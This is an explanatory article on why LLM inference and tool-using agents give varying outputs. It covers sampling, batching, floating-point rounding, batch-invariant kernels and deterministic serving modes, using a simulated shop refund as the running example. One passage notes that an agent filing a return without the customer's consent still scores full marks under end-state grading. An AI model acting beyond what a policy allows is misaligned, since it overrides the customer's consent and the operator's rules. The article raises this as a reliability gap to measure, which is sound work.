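# Instability During Inference and Tool Use in AI Systems: Sources, Measurement and Reliability Engineering

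## How an AI system produces an answer, and what instability means

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model goes into service. Even with fixed weights, sending a model the same request twice can produce two different answers. If the model operates other software, the two runs can also take different actions and cost different amounts. Instability is unwanted variation in a system's outputs, actions or costs while the task and the model weights stay the same.

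How much it matters depends on what the output does. Two versions of a limerick trouble nobody, but two versions of a refund decision might. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop for testing customer-service agents. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results until a task ends. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One of the orders belongs to a fictional customer, Mei Davis, who wants to send back a steel water bottle that cost $54.04. (She also asks about exchanging a pet bed and an office chair, but the bottle is enough to follow.)

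### From a message to an answer

Davis types that she would like to return the bottle. Software cuts her message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. It does the same with the shop's instructions to the model and places them before her message. The model then performs a forward pass, running the whole token sequence through its layers to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule uses those scores to pick one token. The software appends that token to the sequence, and the process repeats with the longer sequence. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 choices, and each choice becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

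The usual decoding rule is a weighted lottery. The software turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws a token at random according to them. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the reply has reached "Your refund is", only two continuations are in play, and "approved" has a logit 0.4 higher than "denied". At temperature 1 the refund goes through with a probability of about 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 69%, and raising it to 2 brings it down to 55%. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score takes all the probability. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the lottery and takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

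Answers can vary even under greedy decoding, although the rule itself contains nothing random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that answers still vary at temperature 0, both from commercial services and from open-source serving programs on a user's own hardware. Many newer models also lack the temperature setting. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of 15 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but had to leave reasoning models, which generate lengthy reasoning before the answer, at their providers' defaults. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

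### Sharing the machine

Explanations of instability often involve two features that save work in the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model for many customers at once.

The first is the KV cache. When the model processes a token, each of its attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, and later tokens need both. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the server stores them. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the handling of a request accordingly. In the prefill phase the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. In the decode phase it generates one token per step, reads the entire cache each time and adds one entry per layer. The cache takes up

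$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

bytes for a model with $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads (parallel units within a layer) of dimension $D$, a sequence of $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 stands for keys and values. For a typical model with 70 billion weights (80 layers, 8 heads, dimension 128, 2 bytes) this comes to 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a text of 128K tokens, half the memory of an H100, a widely used graphics processor. With so much at stake, servers share and move these caches. Requests that begin with the same text, such as the shop's policy, can point to the same stored blocks. So one of two identical requests may find its opening in the cache while the other has to compute it afresh.

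The second feature is batching. Generating a single token requires the processor to read the entire model from memory, which is inefficient for one request. Servers therefore process many requests together, so that each read serves all of them. Early systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones, so the places of short requests sat idle while long ones ran. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of such servers, describes continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves and a waiting one joins after each token step. The request about Davis's refund thus shares the processor with other users' requests, which can change from one token to the next.

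Mathematically, other customers' requests in the same batch should make no difference to a customer's answer. But the size of the batch can alter the order in which the processor adds up rounded numbers, which can change the last digits of her logits. Thinking Machines notes that the server's forward pass can be fully deterministic given exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but the result still varies for a single customer, who neither controls nor sees the other traffic. The traffic also changes how long she waits, because each step takes longer as batches and sequences grow, according to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026).

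### From an answer to an action

So far the model has only produced text. To file a return it needs a tool, and it uses one by producing text of a particular kind. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, made of a tool name and arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, which happens to list refunds among its examples of tools, describes a loop between the model and the developer's application. For the water bottle, a run could go like this:

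1. The application sends the model the shop's policy, a description of the available tools and Davis's message.
2. The model returns a tool call that asks for her order.
3. The application looks up the order and adds the record to the context, the text from which the model works.
4. The model asks Davis to confirm the return and the payment method, because the policy requires her agreement first.
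5. She agrees, and the model produces a call to `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and the identifier of her credit card.
6. The application executes the call, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the result enters the context. The model writes a closing message.

The model only proposes a database call, and the application executes it. The model generates that proposal token by token, like any other text, so anything that can change a word in a reply can also change a digit in an item number. Tool descriptions are text too. OpenAI inserts them into the instructions at the start of the context, where the tokens in a tool's name can shift the logits.

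The sequence of actions and results in one run is its trajectory. Two trajectories can differ and both be acceptable. For example, one run may check the order first, while another may start by asking for the payment method. Yao and colleagues therefore ignore the trajectory and compare the final database with the single correct one, then check that the agent told the customer the necessary figures. They concede that an agent that files the return without asking Davis first breaks the policy and still gets full marks. Checking only end states misses that kind of instability. It also misses variation in the number of tool calls, since a run with three calls and a run with forty can leave identical records.

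### Four ways for the same refund to go differently

Suppose the shop's manager finds that some customers got refunds and others with the same claim did not. This could have four different causes.

An AI system is nondeterministic if the same request can produce different results on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an airline's AI agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Causes of nondeterminism include sampling and batching.

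Sensitivity is a change in result caused by a change in input that should not matter, such as the wording of a request. For example, Davis writes that she wants to return the bottle, the next customer asks to send one back, and only one of them succeeds. Changes in the data the agent reads can have the same effect, such as a renamed field in the order record or a date written as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".

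A third possibility is that a tool failed. The order lookup times out, and the agent either tries again or tells Davis that her order does not exist. The fault lies outside the model, but the agent's response determines what happens next. Rabanser and colleagues treat handling such faults as a form of robustness, alongside robustness to paraphrases and to format changes, and test each separately. Most of their models coped well with the injected faults and format changes, but tolerance of paraphrases varied widely between models. They acknowledge that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice, so good scores on those two tests are weaker evidence than poor ones.

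Finally, answers may differ because of drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time caused by changes in the model, the serving software, the tools or the data. The shop might revise its returns policy while the agent still retrieves the old version, or it might move to a newer model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers that a request without an explicit effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, runs at medium effort, where the predecessor ran at high. At the same setting, the new model tends to think more per turn. A shop that changes only the model's name in its code can therefore see different decisions and different bills. Strictly, the definition of instability covers a changed policy document or default setting under the same weights, but not a new model, which has new weights. The manager sees the same symptom in either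 case but has to look in different places for the cause.

These causes can overlap. If an overnight database update rearranges the fields in a customer's order record and refunds begin to fail, the update is drift and the agent's dependence on field order is sensitivity. One cause can also be mistaken for another. Suppose an agent approves a given request with probability 0.6 on every run, independently. Two runs with identical wording will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. A manager who tries one paraphrase once and gets a denial therefore has very little evidence that the wording was to blame. Distinguishing sensitivity from nondeterminism requires running both wordings repeatedly.

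### Error, and variety on purpose

Accuracy is how close results are to the correct ones, and stability is how close they are to each other. An agent that denies every valid refund request is perfectly stable but always wrong. Two agents can also have the same average accuracy but differ in stability. Suppose each handles the same 100 refund requests and gets 60% of runs right. The first succeeds on the same 60 requests every time, while the second has a 60% chance of success on each request in each run. Over five independent runs, the first gets 60 requests right all five times, and the second about 8 (0.6 to the fifth power is 0.078). Rabanser and colleagues regard the first agent as far easier to manage, because its operator can find the 40 requests it gets wrong and send them to a human. Until the operator does that, the agent will keep getting those 40 wrong.

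Some variation is useful. A writer who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and a programmer may sample several solutions, test each and keep one that passes. A higher temperature is sensible for such uses. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variation can be useful in an agent's route as well as its output, since an agent that explores different paths may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. In the refund example, the wording of the closing message can vary freely and the order of the lookups probably can too, but the amount, the item and the request for consent cannot. Which variation is unwanted therefore depends on what the system is for, and someone has to specify it in writing.

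### What reliability adds

Engineers had a vocabulary for this long before language models. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition, by which a reliable item performs as required and does not fail during a given time and under given conditions. For the refund agent, performing as required could mean filing exactly the return that the policy allows, with the customer's consent, and changing nothing else. The given time could be thirty days, and the conditions could be chats in English about delivered orders, with the current tools and policy.

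The period in the definition matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of requests. If an agent fails on one request in a thousand, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through $N$ requests without a failure is $0.999^N$. At a thousand requests a day, an agent with 99.9% accuracy has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a failure.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition fits AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues hold that it does not transfer directly, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, an agent can meet requests and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing. They propose measuring behaviour as a working substitute until the theory is developed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident in the older methods, provided that a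 reliability claim comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the stated users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds, and the evidence stops being valid when these materially change. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorized action as a failure even if the outcome is right, so the return that Davis never confirmed would count as one.

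The refund agent is close to the best case for the second view, with one policy, a handful of tools and a result that a program can check. An assistant working on the open web is closer to what worries the first group. Even for the refund agent, defining failure takes work. Yao and colleagues ran each of their shop tasks more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates to remove instructions that allowed more than one outcome. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the same benchmark, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

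## Why identical requests get different answers even without random sampling

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so two runs of the same request can give different answers only if their logits differ. The weights and the prompt are identical in both runs, so the difference usually comes from rounding. Processors keep only a few digits of each number, which means the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition, and a server does not always add the same numbers in the same order.

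### How the order of a sum changes the total

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines gives the example of a decimal format with three significant digits. The format can hold 1230 and 23.4 exactly, as 1.23 × 10³ and 2.34 × 10¹. Their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the format stores it as 1250.

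The rounding error in a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, the true sum of 1230, 4, 4 and 4 is 1242. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding from left to right gives 1230, because 1230 + 4 = 1234 rounds back to 1230 each time. Adding in pairs gives 1240, because 1230 + 4 still rounds to 1230, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240.

Unlike addition in school arithmetic, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added it up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

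Language models run on low-precision number formats. Most of the experiments below use bfloat16, which takes 16 bits per number and keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. Computing a logit takes dozens of layers, each of which sums thousands of products, so its last digit can change at many points. The change usually has no visible effect, but if two candidate tokens have nearly equal logits, it can switch which one ranks highest.

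### Thread timing, the common explanation

A graphics processor has many cores working at once; the H100 used in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has 114. A common explanation of nondeterminism is that these cores finish in an order that varies from run to run. If each core adds its share of a sum to a common total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, then the order of the additions also varies, and so do the last digits of the total.

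Thinking Machines accepts that this can happen but argues that it doesn't happen when a server runs a language model. As its first piece of evidence, it multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the calculation uses floating-point numbers and many parallel threads.

The reason lies in how engineers write kernels, the programs that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. If there are many rows to add up, each core can take whole rows and never has to share a total. If several cores do have to share one, each can store its partial sum, and a short final step then adds the partial sums in a fixed order. This costs little, so the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. (Training is different. The developers of the Chinese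 model DeepSeek-V4 describe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) how they had to remove atomic adds from the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights.)

A second test by Thinking Machines traces the variation to batch size, which here is the number of rows multiplied at once. Thinking Machines multiplied only the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, then multiplied all 2,048 rows and compared the first row of the result. Mathematically the two must agree, but they differed by as much as 1,669. (The matrices had entries of up to 1,000, so single products reached a million.) Repeating either calculation with the same batch size gives the same result every time.

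Batch invariance means that a request gets a bitwise identical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Ordinary kernels lack this property, so a request's result can change when the server's traffic changes. The same refund request might share a processing step with three other chats at dawn and with two hundred at noon. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs, because the cause is not specific to GPUs.

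### Where batch size enters the arithmetic

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a row of four numbers and a processor with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it to keep both cores busy. One core adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and a final step adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. If the row is 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and each sum is rounded to three significant digits, the total is 1240 when the row is alone and 1230 when it shares the batch with three others.

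A language model adds up long rows of numbers in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers that represent a token within a manageable range, is the simplest of them. The common variant, RMSNorm, computes

$$y_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

for a token represented by $d$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, with weights $w_i$ from training. The sum of squares is where order matters. With many tokens in the batch, each core handles the whole sum for a token. With only a few, most cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and changes the order.

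In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of $K$ products. Kernels divide the result into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 result divided into 128 by 128 tiles has 64 tiles, which would leave 50 of the 114 cores in the H100 mentioned above idle. To use more cores, a kernel can apply split-K, in which several cores share a tile and each adds up part of the $K$ products. The chip's matrix arithmetic circuits also accept blocks of several sizes, and a kernel that switches to smaller blocks for a small batch may change the internal order of addition.

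For each new token, attention computes a weighted sum over the stored values of all the earlier tokens. Decoding processes only one new token per request, so a quiet server has few separate tasks to give its cores, even when the conversation is long. Kernels then use split-KV, which divides the stored keys and values into stretches and gives each to a different core. If the conversation has 1,000 tokens and the kernel needs four tasks, it makes four stretches of 250. On a busier server it might make two stretches of 500.

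In attention, the way the server splits up a single request can also affect the result. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and processes cached tokens separately from new ones. A text with 80 cached and 48 new tokens takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas the same 128 tokens without a cache take four. So Davis's request can get slightly different logits depending on whether the server still had the shop's policy in its KV cache. "Batch size" is therefore shorthand for everything about the server's momentary state that changes how the additions are grouped. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that serving software also chooses among several kernels for the same operation, partly by the number of tokens in the batch. Switching kernels could change the result even if each were batch-invariant.

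### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the response gives his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but from then on the model was continuing slightly different texts. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

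That replacement is strong evidence for the batch account, because nothing else about the set-up changed. But the test covered only one model and one prompt, and a biography leaves much more room for different wordings than a refund decision does. Xin and colleagues tested two models on questions with definite answers, the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, at three levels of load: 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed between loads on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. The wording therefore often depended on the load, while the answer did so in about 1% to 3% of cases. Average scores barely changed, with the Qwen model's staying between 93.7% and 94.0%.

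Changing the shape of a batch can also change tool calls. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran 188 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models call software functions, and altered only the batch shape. Two of the 188 function calls changed. The sample is small, but a shop that handles a thousand returns a day would notice a rate near 1%.

The same dependence on the batch occurs in text-to-image models, where *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measures it. The researchers know of no tested remedy for these models.

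### Causes other than batch size

The attention routine in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network kernels, can return different results for identical inputs. Thinking Machines had stated that every kernel in a language model's forward pass repeats exactly, and Gond and colleagues had assumed the same. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a batch size of one, the same prompt and greedy decoding, and four repeats produced two or three different texts. In one case, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, one bfloat16 step, at the 280th generated token, and a competing token took the lead. The variation disappeared when they switched off the cuDNN routine. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports the same fault on GH200 chips, where a repeated run matched the original bit for bit at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic setting did not help, but switching off the cuDNN routine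 made all positions match without slowing generation.

Thread timing may still explain that routine's behavior. Neither study looked inside it, and Qi and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism such as atomic adds would take evidence from the kernel itself. Anyone investigating an unstable server should first repeat one request alone on an idle machine, because if the answers still differ, traffic is not the only cause.

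#### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model contains layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and processors with less work have to wait for the busiest one. One remedy, which *OpenMoE* (2024) describes, is to cap the number of tokens each expert processes. Once earlier tokens have filled an expert, it skips later ones. Under an alternative rule, each expert takes the tokens for which the router gives it the highest scores. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that a token left out under this rule has lost its place to another token.

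When a batch mixes tokens from different customers, someone else's long message could use up an expert's capacity and so change the computation for Davis's refund. The result would depend on the batch even without rounding errors, so batch-invariant kernels cannot fix this. Xin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both state that their guarantees require a request's output to depend, mathematically, on that request alone.

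It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens in commercial services. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes caps during inference to shorten the wait for overloaded experts, and lets surplus tokens go to other experts on the same chip. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) instead uses "dropless" routing, which has no caps, so every token gets the experts that the router chose for it. In preliminary experiments, dropless routing performed about as well as the default at the largest numbers of experts.

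Without a cap, a mixture-of-experts layer has the same rounding problem as any other layer, but if two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can also send the token to the other expert. Even so, mixture-of-experts models do not always appear to be less consistent. In 26 checks by Xin and colleagues, most of which changed the other requests in the batch or the use of the cache, the serving program SGLang with its standard settings failed 5 on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 9 on Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts.

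Storing numbers in very few bits can also make a request's answer depend on the other requests in its batch. Some servers store intermediate results in 8 bits and choose a common scale so that the largest value just fits. Xin and colleagues point out that if the server computes this scale over the whole batch, one request's largest value affects the rounding of all the others. Their remedy is a separate scale for each token, or a scale fixed in advance.

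#### Several processors, different machines

Large models do not fit on one graphics processor, so operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix across several. Each processor computes a partial sum, and an operation called an all-reduce adds these together. Two processors need only one addition, but with four or eight the order of the additions can vary, even on a single server. According to Xin and colleagues, serving software chooses the all-reduce method based on how much data the batch produces. Gond and colleagues explain that in the common ring method, the order also depends on a token's position in the batch.

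Changing the number of processors regroups the sums again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with this by arranging all the additions in one binary tree, in which each result combines two earlier ones. The tree is the same for any number of processors, so the totals are also the same.

A different chip or a new software version can bring different kernels with different orders. Thinking Machines notes that its matrix test may give another value on other hardware or another version of PyTorch, though the value will repeat there. The effect on answers can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* varied the number of processors, their type and the batch size for a small reasoning model under greedy decoding in bfloat16. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its responses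 differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. These figures combine the three causes, so they do not show how much is due to hardware. A single machine does not change its chip between two requests, but a provider with a mixed fleet may send the same request to different chips on different days. (Miscompiled or faulty operations can alter results as well, but those are defects, whereas all the orders of addition described here are legitimate.)

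### Fixing the order

Within one installation, the solution is to perform every sum in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines does this by dividing the work the same way at every batch size, even when this leaves some cores idle. In its matrix multiplication test, this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested Thinking Machines' kernels on a different matrix shape and found a peak speed 63% below the standard one.

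Attention still has to be split across cores, because processing a long conversation on one core would be far too slow. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. A list of 1,000 keys and values always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. A longer list gets more pieces, but the boundaries between the existing ones stay where they were. The system also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so 80 cached and 48 new tokens form four blocks, just as 128 new tokens would.

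The server must cut at these boundaries when it splits a long prompt into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post by SGLang's developers, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a piece size of 2,048 and room for 8,192 tokens per chunk. The standard scheduler fills the first chunk by cutting the second prompt wherever space runs out, so the cut depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic version moves the cut to the end of the nearest complete piece and leaves the remainder for the next chunk.

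Thinking Machines measured how much deterministic inference slows down serving, using Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor to generate 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each. The serving program vLLM took 26 seconds with its default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved deterministic version therefore took 1.6 times as long as the default, with kernels that were still largely unoptimised.

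### Deterministic modes in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, have both turned the idea into an option that operators can switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta feature. It runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers list the models they have tested, from a Baidu model with 0.3 billion weights to DeepSeek-V3 and R1. When several processors share a model, the mode also fixes the order of the all-reduce. SGLang's first release in September 2025 did not support mixture-of-experts models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the current manual, includes one among its examples.

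SGLang's mode also covers temperatures above zero. It derives the random numbers for each request from a seed and a hash function, so the same prompt with the same seed should give the same answer. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule, but stayed the same when every request sampled with a temperature.

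The measured costs vary widely:

| Measured by | Engine, model and processors | Cost of the deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 24–46% more time with the two faster attention kernels, 34% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 39–49% higher median response time |
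| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same two models, four H100s | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large mixture-of-experts models | up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

The largest figures need some discounting. In Xin and colleagues' worst cases, requests arrived faster than the deterministic server could handle them, so most of the delay was queueing. When they repeated some tests at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as their own method, which runs close to normal speed. Everyone in the table except LMSYS was also proposing a replacement for the mode they measured. Even so, it is plausible that deterministic modes slow small models on one processor moderately and large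 models on several processors much more.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the modes in vLLM and SGLang deliver identical bits, using two models on one H200. They compared complete sets of logits while varying the batch, the chunking of the prompt and the use of the cache. They also compared tokens generated one by one with the same tokens processed as a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched on all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels, and so did SGLang's with one of them. With the other kernel, SGLang matched on only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generated and prompt tokens. On Google's Gemma3-4B, both programs had mismatches in every category. vLLM's mode with its default attention kernel matched on 193 of 296 batch comparisons and on none of the 90 chunking comparisons.

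Gemma3-4B is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so the result does not contradict the manual. Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs, and a mismatch in the logits may not change the chosen token. Even so, operators should test the mode on an unlisted model before relying on it.

### Cheaper ways to the same bits

Much of the newer work tries to keep the fast kernels. Gond and colleagues observed that rounding seldom changes a token. Their system, LLM-42, generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, variable way, then recomputes them together in a batch of fixed shape, which always gives the same result. It sends the user the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the recomputed token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also overwrites the cached keys and values with the recomputed ones, because small differences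 in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens.

Only requests that need repeatability have to go through this check. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be deterministic, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them and cut output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 kept it at 911. However, LLM-42 has to generate some tokens twice, at worst about 11% of them when every request had to be deterministic.

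Zhao and colleagues fix the shape of the batch in advance. This works because most fast kernels are position-invariant, meaning that in a batch of a given size, a request gets the same result in any slot. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone, then always generates tokens in batches of 256 slots, filling the empty ones with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. CoRun suits a busy server, but with only one active request, it fell behind vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 slots, because nearly all the work went into dummies. Prompts also have to queue behind one another, which can delay replies in a customer chat. Qi and colleagues avoid that queue by processing prompts together in rows of fixed width, and report running more than twice as fast as vLLM's mode.

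Xin and colleagues leave the batches unchanged and fix the choice of kernels. Their software, Detent, analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can influence the selection, and freezes them at settings tuned for the expected traffic. With that tuning, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, the lowest overhead among these methods for large models on several processors. Detent can be much slower when the traffic doesn't match the tuning. With settings meant for short chats, one test on long documents took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings, although the output was still repeatable bit for bit. The work is very recent, and its figures come from its developers.

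*DeepSeek-V4* takes the most thorough approach and builds batch invariance into the model's kernels from the start. For example, its developers wrote two attention kernels, one that keeps each conversation on a single core and one that spreads it over several, and designed both to add numbers in the same order. They call the overhead negligible. If others confirm this, the high overheads in the table would be due more to immature kernels than to determinism itself.

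Ordinary testing can miss differences caused by batching. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), on AI agents that write and optimise kernels, points out that a kernel can agree numerically with a reference and still give different bits at different batch sizes. Qin and colleagues wrote a serving engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change the logits. It also passed all 5,488 of their bitwise comparisons. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

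Another option is to use higher numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. Differences in the order of arithmetic operations then have smaller effects, so they less often change which token the model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues note that higher precision reduces the divergence but doesn't eliminate it.

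Most of these guarantees cover a single installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude other chips, kernel versions, number formats and degrees of tensor parallelism from theirs. After upgrading the serving software, an operator may therefore find that repeating a request still gives the same answer each time, but that some answers differ from those given before the upgrade.

### Wrong answers and different wordings

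A deterministic server repeats its mistakes, and the definition of determinism used by Qin and colleagues does not require correct output. In the GSM8K test by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode produced identical text at every load, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B it got the same 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong each time. Detent was also repeatable but added numbers in a different order, so its output could differ from SGLang's. The two were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference.

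One request can therefore have several repeatable answers, with no particular reason to treat any one of them as the right one. When two tokens nearly tie, fixing the order of addition makes the same token win every time, but which token wins still depends on how large engineers chose to make the pieces of the sum. If "approved" and "denied" are that close for Davis's refund, a deterministic server will always give her the same decision, and neither she nor the shop can see that the two were nearly tied.

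The guarantee also does not cover sensitivity to wording or format. "Return" and "send back" are different tokens that lead to different logits, and no kernel can make those logits equal. Few requests in live service are identical token for token, so bitwise repeatability helps customers less than it helps engineers. An engineer can use it to replay a failed request exactly, or to change one word of the prompt and know that any difference in the answer comes from that word.

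## How decoding and long reasoning enlarge small differences

How much a rounding difference changes an answer depends on how close the competing tokens' scores are and how much text the model still has to write.

### When a disturbance changes a token

Suppose greedy decoding has to choose between token $a$, with logit $z_a$, and token $b$, with a slightly lower logit $z_b$. The gap between them is $g = z_a - z_b$. In another run, rounding adds an error $e_a$ to the first logit and $e_b$ to the second. Token $b$ overtakes if $z_b + e_b > z_a + e_a$, which is the same as

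$$e_b - e_a > g.$$

Rounding therefore changes the token only if it shifts the two logits relative to each other by more than the gap. If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the relative shift is at most $2\varepsilon$, so rounding cannot change the token when the gap is wider than $2\varepsilon$. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) derives this threshold. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for every competing token, because the third-ranked token can also overtake the first if its error is large enough.

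Suppose that exact arithmetic would give "approved" a logit of 20.06 and "denied" 20.03. In bfloat16, whose values in this range are 0.125 apart, both round to 20, and the software has to break the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token with the lower ID. If a different order of addition brings "denied" to 20.07, which is past the midpoint of 20.0625, it rounds up to 20.125 and becomes the higher logit, so a change of 0.04 decides the refund. In float16, another 16-bit format, neighbouring values in this range are about 0.016 apart, so 20.06 and 20.03 stay distinct and in the right order. If "approved" had a logit of 22, a rounding error of this size would not change the choice in either format.

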